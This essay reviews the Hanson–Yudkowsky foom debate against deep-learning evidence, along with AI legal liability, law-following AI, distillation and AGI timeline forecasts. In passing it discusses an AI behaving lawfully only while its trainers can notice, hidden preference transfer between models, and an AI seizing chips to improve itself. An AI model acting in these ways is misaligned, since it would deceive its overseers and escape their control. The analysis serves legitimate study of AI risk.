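Human law assumes that each person has one body and cannot make another adult overnight. If every AI had a vote, an AI that could copy itself a million times would have a million votes. Brin thinks AI citizenship might work if the number of distinct individuals were limited, but someone would have to decide how different two copies must be to count as separate individuals. A strict limit would also resemble the controls on reproduction that people find intolerable for themselves.

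Liability raises a similar problem. Suppose an AI with $10 million creates a copy with no money and gives it a dangerous job. If the copy causes $1 million of damage, the victims can sue the copy and get nothing, or try to hold the original responsible. Brin's rule that a registered AI must vouch for weaker ones offers a solution by making the original answer for the copy. But copies can change after they separate, and an AI that had to pay for everything its copies did might never make one. If it could easily disown them, it would have little reason to be careful.

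The threat of deleting one copy also does little to deter an AI that cares only about its goal, as long as other copies can continue the work. Fines may deter it better, since the lost money can't buy computing power for any of the copies. Salib and Goldstein treat all copies with the same goal as a single player, which simplifies their model but leaves courts to work out which copies belong together.

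### Why shared values would be better, if people could check them

Katja Grace, a researcher who later led AI Impacts, answered Hanson by distinguishing two meanings of "shared values". Two people may each value their own pleasure, but this gives neither a reason to please the other. Supporters of Friendly AI want an AI that cares about other people's pleasure as well. Grace thought this would, in principle, be far better than trade. Trading with the world economy makes people rich, she argued, but they would do much better if the economy were devoted above all to making them happy.

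A strong objection to the claim that values hardly matter is that law and trade help people who own something or have something to sell. An AI that cared about people would also help those who had nothing, and would need no other reason to keep people alive once their labour was worthless.

Grace nevertheless agreed with Hanson that law would deserve more attention, because it is much easier to check whether someone obeys a simple rule than whether they share your values. If an AI is cleverer than its owners, they cannot predict everything it will do, so they cannot easily tell whether a surprising action serves their interests or betrays them. She compared AIs to companies. Inspectors already find it hard to learn whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and would find it almost impossible to learn whether its policy on breaks was the best one according to everyone's values.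 Most people would also have to trust whoever had built the AI, since they could not examine its values themselves.

She added that if one AI suddenly became powerful enough to control everything, nobody could make it obey the law, so its values would matter instead. She thought rules would matter more if AIs improved in steps and none became stronger than the rest of society for a long time. Hanson's preference for law therefore depends on his doubts about a local intelligence explosion, or "foom", and someone who expects one has no reason to share it.

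### Obeying the law as a value

One reader of Hanson's 2009 argument asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other values too, such as non-violence. Hanson and Grace could reply that a robot does not have to value the law, because people and companies often obey it only to avoid punishment. But the threat of punishment works only if someone can catch and punish the robot, and it fails when the robot expects to get away with breaking the law. Hanson himself pointed out that people try to raise their children to be law-abiding, so they do not rely on the police alone.

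In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers train AIs to be motivated to obey the law. They also think the law could impose duties on AIs without making them legal persons. Their proposal would suit states such as Utah better than Salib and Goldstein's plan, which relies on outside incentives and gives AIs property so that they have something to lose. The two approaches could work together, since fines might deter an AI whose training had failed.

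Obeying the law is a narrower goal than sharing all human values. Laws are written down, and courts settle many of the disputes about what they mean. But developers would still have to instil this one value reliably, which is a smaller version of the problem that Friendly AI was meant to solve. An AI that behaved lawfully during training might do so only because it expected its trainers to notice a crime.

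An AI that obeyed every law could still do people great harm. It could outbid them for land and food, or persuade legislators to change laws that got in its way. Brin expects clever AIs to find loopholes in any built-in code, as powerful people always have. Developers would also have to decide which country's law an AI should follow when laws conflict, and whether it should obey government orders that violate the country's constitution.

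## Did Hanson or Yudkowsky predict deep learning better?

Many of Hanson and Yudkowsky's smaller claims about how AI would develop can now be checked against deep learning, which trains large neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers, or weights. Hanson's larger belief, that no single AI will outrun the rest of the world, cannot be checked yet.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, scores the two men on seven claims by whether a believer in Hanson or a believer in Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. To avoid cherry-picking quotations, its author used only the 700-page debate book, which contains material from 2008 to 2013, and considered only claims on which strong evidence had since emerged. The author put Hanson slightly ahead, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

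This test compares how likely each man's view made the outcome. If one view gave it an 80% chance and the other 20%, someone who had trusted both equally should now trust the first four times as much. But neither man attached numbers to most of his claims. Hanson had raised this problem in 2008, when Yudkowsky reprinted some old forecasts by Kurzweil. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, he commented that a fair score needs a probability for each item and somebody else's forecast of the same things. The debate contains rival forecasts but few probabilities. A later reviewer of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought that if readers still disagree about who was right after the evidence is in, the predictions may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

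### Cyc and brain emulation

Yudkowsky's clearest success concerns Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts. Cyc stores "Bob works as an engineer" as a link between a symbol for Bob and a symbol for engineers, and a separate program draws logical conclusions from millions of such links. Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules, and concluded from it that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little.

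Hanson found this plausible. He admired the size of Cyc's collection and expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky called nearly all of it fake knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless label to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would still play just as well, but Cyc would understand little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson answered that scrambling every word a person spoke or heard would also leave that person unable to hold a conversation.

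The 2023 verdict favored Yudkowsky, and nothing since has weakened it. The developers of leading language models did not need Cyc's facts, though Cyc still had customers and its reasoning is easier to audit than a neural network's. Hanson had conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. One commenter thought the verdict should have favored Hanson, arguing that hand-written logic was slow but the only way to achieve real intelligence. That was a minority view in 2023, and it is harder to defend now that language models can solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming.

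However, Yudkowsky's test was less convincing than his conclusion. A language model also begins with meaningless labels, because software turns each piece of text into a number before the network processes it. The network then learns how the labels relate from a huge amount of text. Cyc's weakness was that people had to enter the relations by hand, and it never became good at learning more on its own. Lenat's belief that a system needs to know a great deal before it can learn quickly has held up better than Cyc did.

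Yudkowsky was also closer to the truth about ems, the emulated brains that Hanson thought slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judges that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, making Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. In 2024, Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is only a step towards a working emulation.

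This should not count heavily against Hanson, because he was nearly undecided. If he had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 90%, the result would only double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour.

### What one AI can pass to another

The two men disagreed about how easily AIs could share knowledge, which affects how far a leader can get ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody in 2008 could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI. He expected sharing to remain difficult even between AIs with the same design. If two of them each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on their separate concepts of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He expected sharing to get harder before it got easier as AIs became more sophisticated.

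Hanson thought the variety of AI designs was a sign of an immature field. He argued that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on a few, and that common standards make sharing easier. The 2023 post called him the clear winner. By then, most leading systems used one kind of neural network, the transformer. Developers routinely reused parts of trained networks and had connected language models to image-processing systems. They could also merge some networks by averaging their weights.

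This was the most disputed verdict in the comments. One reader objected that developers usually train each new language model from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Averaging networks works only if they started from the same weights and shared much of their early training. Others answered that developers had cheaper methods, such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Hobbyists were already using text from GPT-4 to improve much smaller models.

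Distillation has since become much more important. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. The company then used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, to train models from the separate Qwen and Llama families. One distilled Qwen model scored 72.6% on a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same Qwen base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Developers can therefore transfer skills from one company's model to another's, and this can work better than training the second model by trial and error.

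Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can also pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

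This result supports part of Yudkowsky's apple argument, since what a network learns internally depends on its own history. He had also allowed an exception for related AIs designed to trade, but nobody designed the models in the owl experiment to communicate. Hanson was right about the practical question, because text carries enough skill for a rival to match some of a leader's gains.

According to the post, Hanson was even more clearly right about whether improvements to one AI would help others. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could change its own code more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so its gains would stay local. By 2011 he accepted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his general position. A better transformer can now help with speech, images and text.

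One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky, because the "code" that matters is the weights, and an adjustment that helps one network is nearly useless to another. The objection is fair, but Hanson is still right about the improvements people have made so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its full training method, and DeepSeek published its own method four months later. Human researchers made both advances, so this is weaker evidence about an AI that alters itself in ways no human understands.

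### Computing power against algorithms

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was that better algorithms would matter much more than computing power. In 2008 he suspected that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He called this a rough guess that wasn't based on real numbers. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously".

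Hanson's phrase is a good description of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012. Its main techniques already existed, but running them on graphics processors let its makers train a much larger network in about a week. According to figures the post's author gave in the comments, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold from 2012 to 2020, while algorithms became about 44 times as efficient. Together, these make a gain of 440,000 times, or nearly 19 doublings, of which algorithms account for between five and six.

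Commenters disagreed about what those figures mean. One objected that the 44-fold gain came from a single benchmark and did not represent algorithms in general. Another thought that sending the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008 would have helped more than sending back modern chips, because researchers spent most of the intervening years working out what to try. This is a reasonable defence of the importance of algorithms, but it does not show that a desktop would have been enough, because people in 2008 who had the paper would still have needed to build a supercomputer.

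Later research complicates the comparison. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, but attributed 60% to 95% of recent gains to using more computing power. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits did not depend on scale explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from switching to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows as they get larger.

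So algorithms have mattered a great deal, as Yudkowsky expected, but the most important advance worked well only with enormous computing power and would have done little on a desktop. Yudkowsky has since said that AI needs so much computing power because its researchers are limited, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right that a design needing much less computing power exists, but his earlier view would still have been a poor guide to what people built.

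### The worth of human knowledge

Hanson thought that AIs would need much of what people have learned over thousands of years. He imagined giving some people better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. The rest of us would still outcompete them, he said, because we would have civilisation's knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that humans had beaten animals with millions of years' more experience because humans had a better mental architecture.

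In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero seemed to strongly support Yudkowsky. It learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and within days surpassed centuries of human expertise. Yudkowsky said that people's accumulated knowledge was supposed to protect them from sudden gains by an AI, and that the program had done without it. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge.

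*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, another LessWrong post, gives a better reason for caution. A tiny program can predict exactly how any move will change a Go board, so a computer can generate as many realistic practice games as it needs. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. It learned in little time, but it did not learn more from each game than a human does. An AI learning medicine or diplomacy has no exact simulation of the world to practise in.

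The 2023 post also cites DeepMind's *StarCraft II* agent, which started by imitating human players. It wrongly says the same of OpenAI's agent for the video game *Dota 2*. That agent began with random weights and learned by playing itself, though people designed its rewards. The stronger evidence for Hanson was GPT-4, which learned from a large share of everything people have written. The author still declined to name a winner, because nobody knew whether future AI would look more like GPT-4 or AlphaGo Zero. One commenter thought the point should go to Hanson.

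Reasoning models combine the two approaches. DeepSeek trained one, R1-Zero, by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct ones, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. Its average score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. But the underlying model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. A network with random weights would almost never solve a competition problem, so it would have had almost no rewards to learn from.

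AIs therefore seem to start from human knowledge, and practice can take them further wherever a computer can check the result. This supports Yudkowsky more than the evidence from 2023 did, when leading language models relied mostly on imitation. Hanson still has a slight advantage, because nobody has produced a broadly capable AI without human text. How long he keeps it depends on how many valuable skills can be checked quickly. A program can test a mathematical answer in a fraction of a second, but testing a new drug may take years.

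### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten insights, or even one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, whereas Hanson expected many small ones. The 2023 post leans towards Hanson and cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described GPT-4 as the product of many little advances over GPT-3. A commenter replied that the transformer was a very simple idea, and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in using more computing power. The commenter bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4, including its efficiency, with simple code and at most two new insights.

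DeepSeek's V3 model came close in December 2024. It performed about as well as GPT-4, and its training used less computing power than outsiders estimate GPT-4's did. But its efficiency came from many refinements, including a network that activates only a small part of itself for each word and arithmetic with less precise numbers. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single design change produced most of the efficiency gain they measured. Both small refinements and large insights have mattered, so who predicted better depends on whether one judges by the number of ideas or by how much each contributed.

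Yudkowsky has claimed a related success. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said Hanson had thought AIs would need separate training for many specialised domains. He recalled replying that humans can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", and said GPT-3 had turned out even simpler and more general than he had argued. The post's author searched the debate book for this example and could not find it. The book does contain Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to do biological research as well as a person would have to be able to learn many other jobs, but that claim is about broad ability, not simple design.

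One commenter suggested postponing judgment on most of the seven items and looking at the largest changes since the debate. In the commenter's view, short timelines and very general architectures clearly favoured Yudkowsky, while the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their products to the world clearly favoured Hanson. This seems fairer than a simple count. Yudkowsky's institute had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, whereas the leading developers are large companies with paying customers. But their models are far more general than Hanson, who admired Cyc, would probably have expected.

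### The scores and what they leave open

| Claim | Who was nearer | How secure the verdict is |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc was a poor route to AI | Yudkowsky | Very secure |
| AI would come before ems | Yudkowsky | Secure, but Hanson was nearly undecided |
| AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned | Hanson | Moderate: skills cross as text, but internal content mostly passes between close relatives |
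| Improvements would stay with one project | Hanson | Secure for human discoveries, untested for AIs that redesign themselves |
| Algorithms would matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Secure for the period since 2012 |
| Human knowledge would matter little | Hanson, slightly | Weak, and weaker since reasoning models |
| A few insights would be enough | Neither clearly | Weak |
| One design would handle many kinds of task | Yudkowsky | Moderate: the result is clear, but his prediction was not |
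| AI would need large investment and sell its products widely | Hanson | Secure |

The 2023 author thought these results supported Hanson's habit of relying on ideas that have already made successful predictions elsewhere. His economic ideas about common standards and shared improvements worked well, but he did worse when choosing between technical approaches, as with Cyc and ems.

None of these items shows whether a local explosion can occur. Yudkowsky expected the real foom to begin when an AI could do AI research as well as people can, and all the evidence in the table comes from systems that human researchers designed. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that every year without foom is further evidence against it. That is true only to the extent that foom could already have happened, so if foom requires an AI that can replace its own designers, the years before such an AI exists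 provide little evidence against it.

His mistake about computing power does make it much less likely that an AI in somebody's basement would suddenly outgrow the world, which is one version of his scenario. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ calculations, and that all the high-end AI chips of 2023 together could do about 10²⁶ a day. If each further step needs ten times as many calculations, an AI that had seized all those chips would need ten days for its next step on the high estimate, but only 2.4 hours on the low one. The world has many more chips now, which shortens both times. An AI that could improve itself without complete retraining might avoid the wait, and one that started in a large company's data centre would already have far more computing power than a basement could hold. Yudkowsky had said in the debate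 that he could not rule out a project of that kind.

Hanson's success in predicting sharing does not necessarily mean that people are safe. Yudkowsky thought that even if AIs traded their improvements, humans would be left behind, because a biological brain cannot install them. He compared humanity in that situation to a country where nobody can invest or adopt new technology.

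## How the critics' dates and favoured designs fared

The 2008 debate was mostly about how AI would develop, not when it would arrive. The critics' dates varied widely. Goertzel suggested in 2006 that ten years might be enough. Kurzweil chose 2029 more than two decades ago and has kept to it. Hanson expected to wait at least a century. A missed date or a losing design does not show that a critic was wrong about the danger, but some of the critics' reassurances depended on their dates or designs.

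### Early dates on both sides

Goertzel made his 2006 forecast in the title of a talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had only seven years left, according to live coverage by The New Atlantis (2009). He added that the ten-year forecast had applied only "if we really tried".

Goertzel's date, 2016, passed with no Singularity. He can say that nobody really tried, and his projects never had much money. He has joked that if he had thought of applying his early network designs to digital currency, he would have invented Bitcoin and could have paid for his research. But a forecast that depends on people really trying is almost impossible to refute, because its author can always say that they should have tried harder.

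OpenCog's published roadmap gave a more definite forecast of full human-level AGI by 2019 to 2021, but those years also passed without it. In October 2025 Goertzel expected AGI in roughly 2029, perhaps a little sooner. His expected date had slipped by 13 years in the 19 years since his talk. Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), apparently by Goertzel, calls human-level AGI during 2026 possible but not probable.

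The Singularity Institute's forecasts did no better. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the AI it planned to build to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. By 2014, according to someone who had discussed it with him, he did not expect AGI within 20 years. The failed dates count against Yudkowsky as much as against Goertzel, and they show that both men badly misjudged how hard it is to build a mind. They have less bearing on whether such a mind would be dangerous, because arguments about its goals don't depend on when it is built.

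### What AGI researchers expected in 2009

Goertzel also asked other people for dates, surveying 21 participants with his father Ted and the risk researcher Seth Baum at AGI-09, a conference on general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven worked or studied at universities and all but four were actively doing AI research. Participants estimated when an AI would pass a Turing test, which means conversing well enough to be mistaken for a human. They also estimated when an AI could solve problems as well as a child of about eight, do science worthy of a Nobel prize, or surpass humans altogether.

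AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 (10% chance), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). AI Impacts warns that people who attend a conference like AGI-09 are probably unusually optimistic about dates. Open Philanthropy had similar complaints about most early surveys, and described Hanson's rival sample as people he "happened to ask".

These medians have held up fairly well. When participants asked which Turing test was meant, the organisers suggested an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might trick its way through five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges talked to a person and a machine and decided which was the human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A machine therefore passed the easier test between the 10% and 50% dates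 for the harder one.

One participant thought the schoolchild's test might be passed first, through progress in language processing, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Critics of language models now make a similar criticism. Another participant expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test, because an AI doing science would not have to fake human weaknesses.

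Most participants underestimated how much money would matter. When they imagined $100 billion a year for AGI research, they moved their dates by only a few years, although some questionnaires gave the sum as $1 billion by mistake. Several thought so much money would slow progress by attracting people who cared more about funding and administration than research. Many expected the breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated theorists. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) put the year's investment in AI equipment at about $600 billion. He said the best explanation he had heard for the sudden improvement in AI agents in late 2025 was that developers had again used more data and computing power.

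*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that a majority also favoured "integrative" designs, which combine several techniques. Goertzel himself preferred such designs and had organised these conferences since 2006, so his guests were likely to share his preference.

The answers about danger are awkward for Goertzel. Participants estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Most thought the builder made a difference, as Goertzel does, but four of the 21 put the chance above 60% whoever built it. Goertzel published these results in February 2010, so when he attacked the Scary Idea that October, he knew that almost a fifth of a group friendly to AGI thought a bad outcome more likely than not.

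### OpenCog and Hyperon as a bet on a design

Goertzel's work on an integrative design goes back to the early 1990s, when he wrote programs meant to find patterns and organise themselves. They led to nothing practical. He wondered whether they were too small or fundamentally flawed, and his company Webmind tried to make them larger by running them across the internet. After Webmind he built a more tightly organised system, Novamente, and then OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, as mostly a new system built on the same theory of mind.

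Hyperon is built around the Atomspace, a store of linked items that can represent facts, procedures or goals. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, stores programs there too, so the system can examine and rewrite its own procedures. Logical reasoning, evolutionary search and neural networks all work on this shared memory, so if one method gets stuck, another should be able to help. A language model, by contrast, relies on one large network for nearly everything.

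The 2023 paper predicted that human-level AGI would "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures", including current language models and anything centred on them. Goertzel has said much the same about each new advance. In January 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT was "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress towards human-level AGI. In October 2024 he called OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a big step, but not exactly towards AGI. In 2025 he still thought that larger language models would not reach AGI, but that the same trends in hardware, software and investment would soon produce a system that did.

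So far Goertzel's design has fared worse than language models. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, systems built around language models could complete software tasks that would take a professional a day or more, and one of OpenAI's models had disproved an important conjecture in geometry. Neither OpenCog nor Hyperon has shown comparable ability. Language models may still fail to reach AGI, since a method can lead for years and then stall, but Goertzel had expected their missing parts to hold them back much sooner.

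Goertzel now uses language models too. Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a summary of one of his talks, describes a design from February 2026 in which Hyperon decides when to call on language models, logical reasoners and other components. This makes his prediction harder to test, because the leading companies also give their models memory, search and tools for running code. If one of these combinations became an AGI, he could credit the additions while the company credited the model. A fairer test would remove each part in turn and measure the remaining ability.

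This failure matters more to the question of danger than Goertzel's missed dates. In 2025 he presented Hyperon as a path to *beneficial* AGI, but if a language model reaches AGI first, the capacity for moral reflection he hopes to give Hyperon will not protect anyone.

### Hanson's distance to human level

Hanson arrived at his much later date by asking experienced researchers how far their fields had come. In 2012 he attended a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, a subject he had worked on two decades earlier. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true, and only 7.9% both relevant and important enough to count as describing a notable event. Hanson thought this was good for such a difficult problem.

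In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, without speeding up noticeably. A few others at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. In his book about ems, he estimated that even half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level.

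Hanson continued to collect answers until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, though he had seen progress accelerate. Boi Faltings said that computers had already surpassed people 20 years earlier at solving problems with many constraints. Hanson asked everyone to judge the field as people had defined it two decades before, so that they would not choose only the areas that had gone well.

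AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated from about 15 of these answers and did the same with a much larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It defined human-level AI as the point at which the median subfield reached human level.

| Who answered | Number of answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, all with at least 20 years in their field | about 15 | 372 years |
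| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

After seeing these results, Hanson suggested that the difference came from experience, and the table partly supports him. Veterans may have a better idea of how hard the remaining problems are. But they also include the slow early years in their average, and 67% of respondents to the 2016 survey thought progress in their field was accelerating.

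A steady speed-up would shorten the estimate greatly. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in its first 20 years. At a constant pace, it would need another 380 years to finish. If its pace doubled every ten years from the start, it would need about 39 more, and if it doubled every five years, about 21. Hanson did ask about acceleration, and only four of the nine experts whose views are on record reported any. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that some researchers may think of steady exponential growth as a constant pace. In that case, their answers would be consistent with a much earlier date than Hanson inferred.

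The error is clearest in language. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implies that computers would match people in about 2093. Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implies about 2196, though he also reported a noticeable acceleration over the previous five years. Within a decade, language models could translate, summarise and answer questions well enough that many people paid for them. Robotic grasping, where Dollar saw little progress, still lags far behind. The method also treats each field separately, whereas deep learning spread from a few successful fields to many others.

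Experts asked directly for a date have mostly given one that is decades away. The 2016 group's median was 2056, the same year calculated from their progress estimates. According to AI Impacts, the median was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its experts' median was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Hanson could still be right, since he forecast more than a century and only 14 years have passed. But his forecast depended on progress continuing at its old pace, and in several fields it has not.

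Hanson's advice about safety depended on his date. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that it made no sense to build a research field long before anyone needed it, and that work should start when the time left was roughly as long as the field would take to build. If that takes 20 years and AI arrives in the 2040s, his rule would have had people start in the 2020s, soon after he told them to wait. His doubts about foom do not depend on the date in this way, because leaks and trade would restrain a leading project in 2035 as much as in 2135.

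### Jobs and revenue

Hanson distrusted impressive demonstrations and preferred to watch the economy, and he suggested tracking how much work employers had automated. He told AI Impacts that experts give much later dates when asked when most people will lose their jobs than when asked when computers will be able to do nearly everything. He found the gap troubling, because employers would presumably use computers as soon as they were cheaper than workers.

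He and the researcher Keller Scholl did this for 1999 to 2019, using experts' ratings of how automated 832 kinds of American job were. The same features of a job predicted automation throughout those 20 years, and they found no sign of a revolution in its pattern or amount. Greater automation had not predicted changes in pay or employment either. This was good evidence against the claim that an AI revolution was already visible in 2019, but weak evidence about what would come next, since the period ended before companies began to use language models widely.

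Revenue figures now look different. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached $47 billion in May 2026. He estimates that the company sells access to its models for more than twice what it costs to run them, and he takes this as strong evidence that customers find AI useful. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, but that would be only about 0.2% of the world economy, so Hanson can fairly say that AI has not yet transformed it.

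The recent figures also show that extending a short trend is unreliable. Hanson's method assumes too little change in the pace of progress, while this one assumes that an exceptional pace will last. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown at a 116-fold annual rate over the previous three months, and that at this pace it would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028. He did not take this seriously as a forecast. Reuters reported that the company's revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which is growth of roughly four to seven times a year.

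### Kurzweil's 2029 and the wager with Kapor

Kurzweil extended trends too, but he expected them to be exponential. *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006) contains notes on a talk in which he explained why people could be confident of an AI able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. He said that an inventor's success depends on timing, so inventors should study the mathematics of technological trends. He also acknowledged the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that nobody could yet tell a machine to tie its shoelaces.

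In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, feelings and a lifetime of experience, so a machine could not imitate it under close questioning. Kurzweil thought a machine could learn enough about human life by reading.

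Their test is much harder than the one GPT-4.5 passed. Three judges each question the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. Each conversation is 24 times as long as in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and the judges can look for any weakness. Language models are already evidence for Kurzweil's side of the argument about reading, because they learned to talk convincingly about experiences they never had. If a machine passed, Kurzweil would win the bet, but this would not vindicate his optimism about danger, which depends on people merging with AI.

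Whether AI will match people more generally by 2029 is much less certain. The most closely watched measure of progress comes from METR, a group that times skilled people on software tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. Wiblin reports that this length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months afterwards, a rate that multiplies it by eight in a year. The best models can now often complete tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, but METR has run out of long enough tasks and considers readings above 16 hours unreliable.

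Wiblin gives several reasons not to treat these hours as a measure of general ability. The tasks are clearly specified, and most are in programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their efforts. METR's human workers also start with no knowledge of the code, so someone familiar with it might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. Correcting for that would erase only about 13 months of the models' progress if task lengths kept doubling every four months. Reliability may be a bigger obstacle. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks of the length a model completes half the time, it always completes a third, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest. An employer can have the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but still needs people for those it never does.

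Outside programming, AI managers in experiments with a real café and a real shop still struggled with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. Hanson thought people overlooked messy tasks like these when they were impressed by a program like AlphaGo. Opinion has also changed quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade, but two months later he said they were transforming his profession.

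Kurzweil's date no longer looks eccentric, although it is still earlier than most experts' forecasts, which are often for something harder. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. An AI could fool the judges in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor in 2029 and still be decades from that level.

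## Is AI progress local and self-accelerating?

Kurzweil and Hanson estimated when AI will match people, while Yudkowsky fears what will happen around that time. His fear combines the claims that capability will collect in a single project and that AI will speed up its own development. Either could be true without the other. AI could speed up progress across the whole industry, or one company could pull ahead just by hiring better engineers and buying more chips. Data from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to test the claims separately.

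### How long a lead lasts

The research institute Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times by mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

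These figures count models, so some of the changes may be a company replacing its own leading model. They also don't show how far ahead each leader was. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives some idea of the gaps, using ratings from a website where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic came first with 1,503 points, and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. By the standard formula for such ratings, Anthropic would win about 53% of votes against OpenAI and about 61% against the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had 1,424 points. But voters may not notice the differences between models that matter most for AI research.

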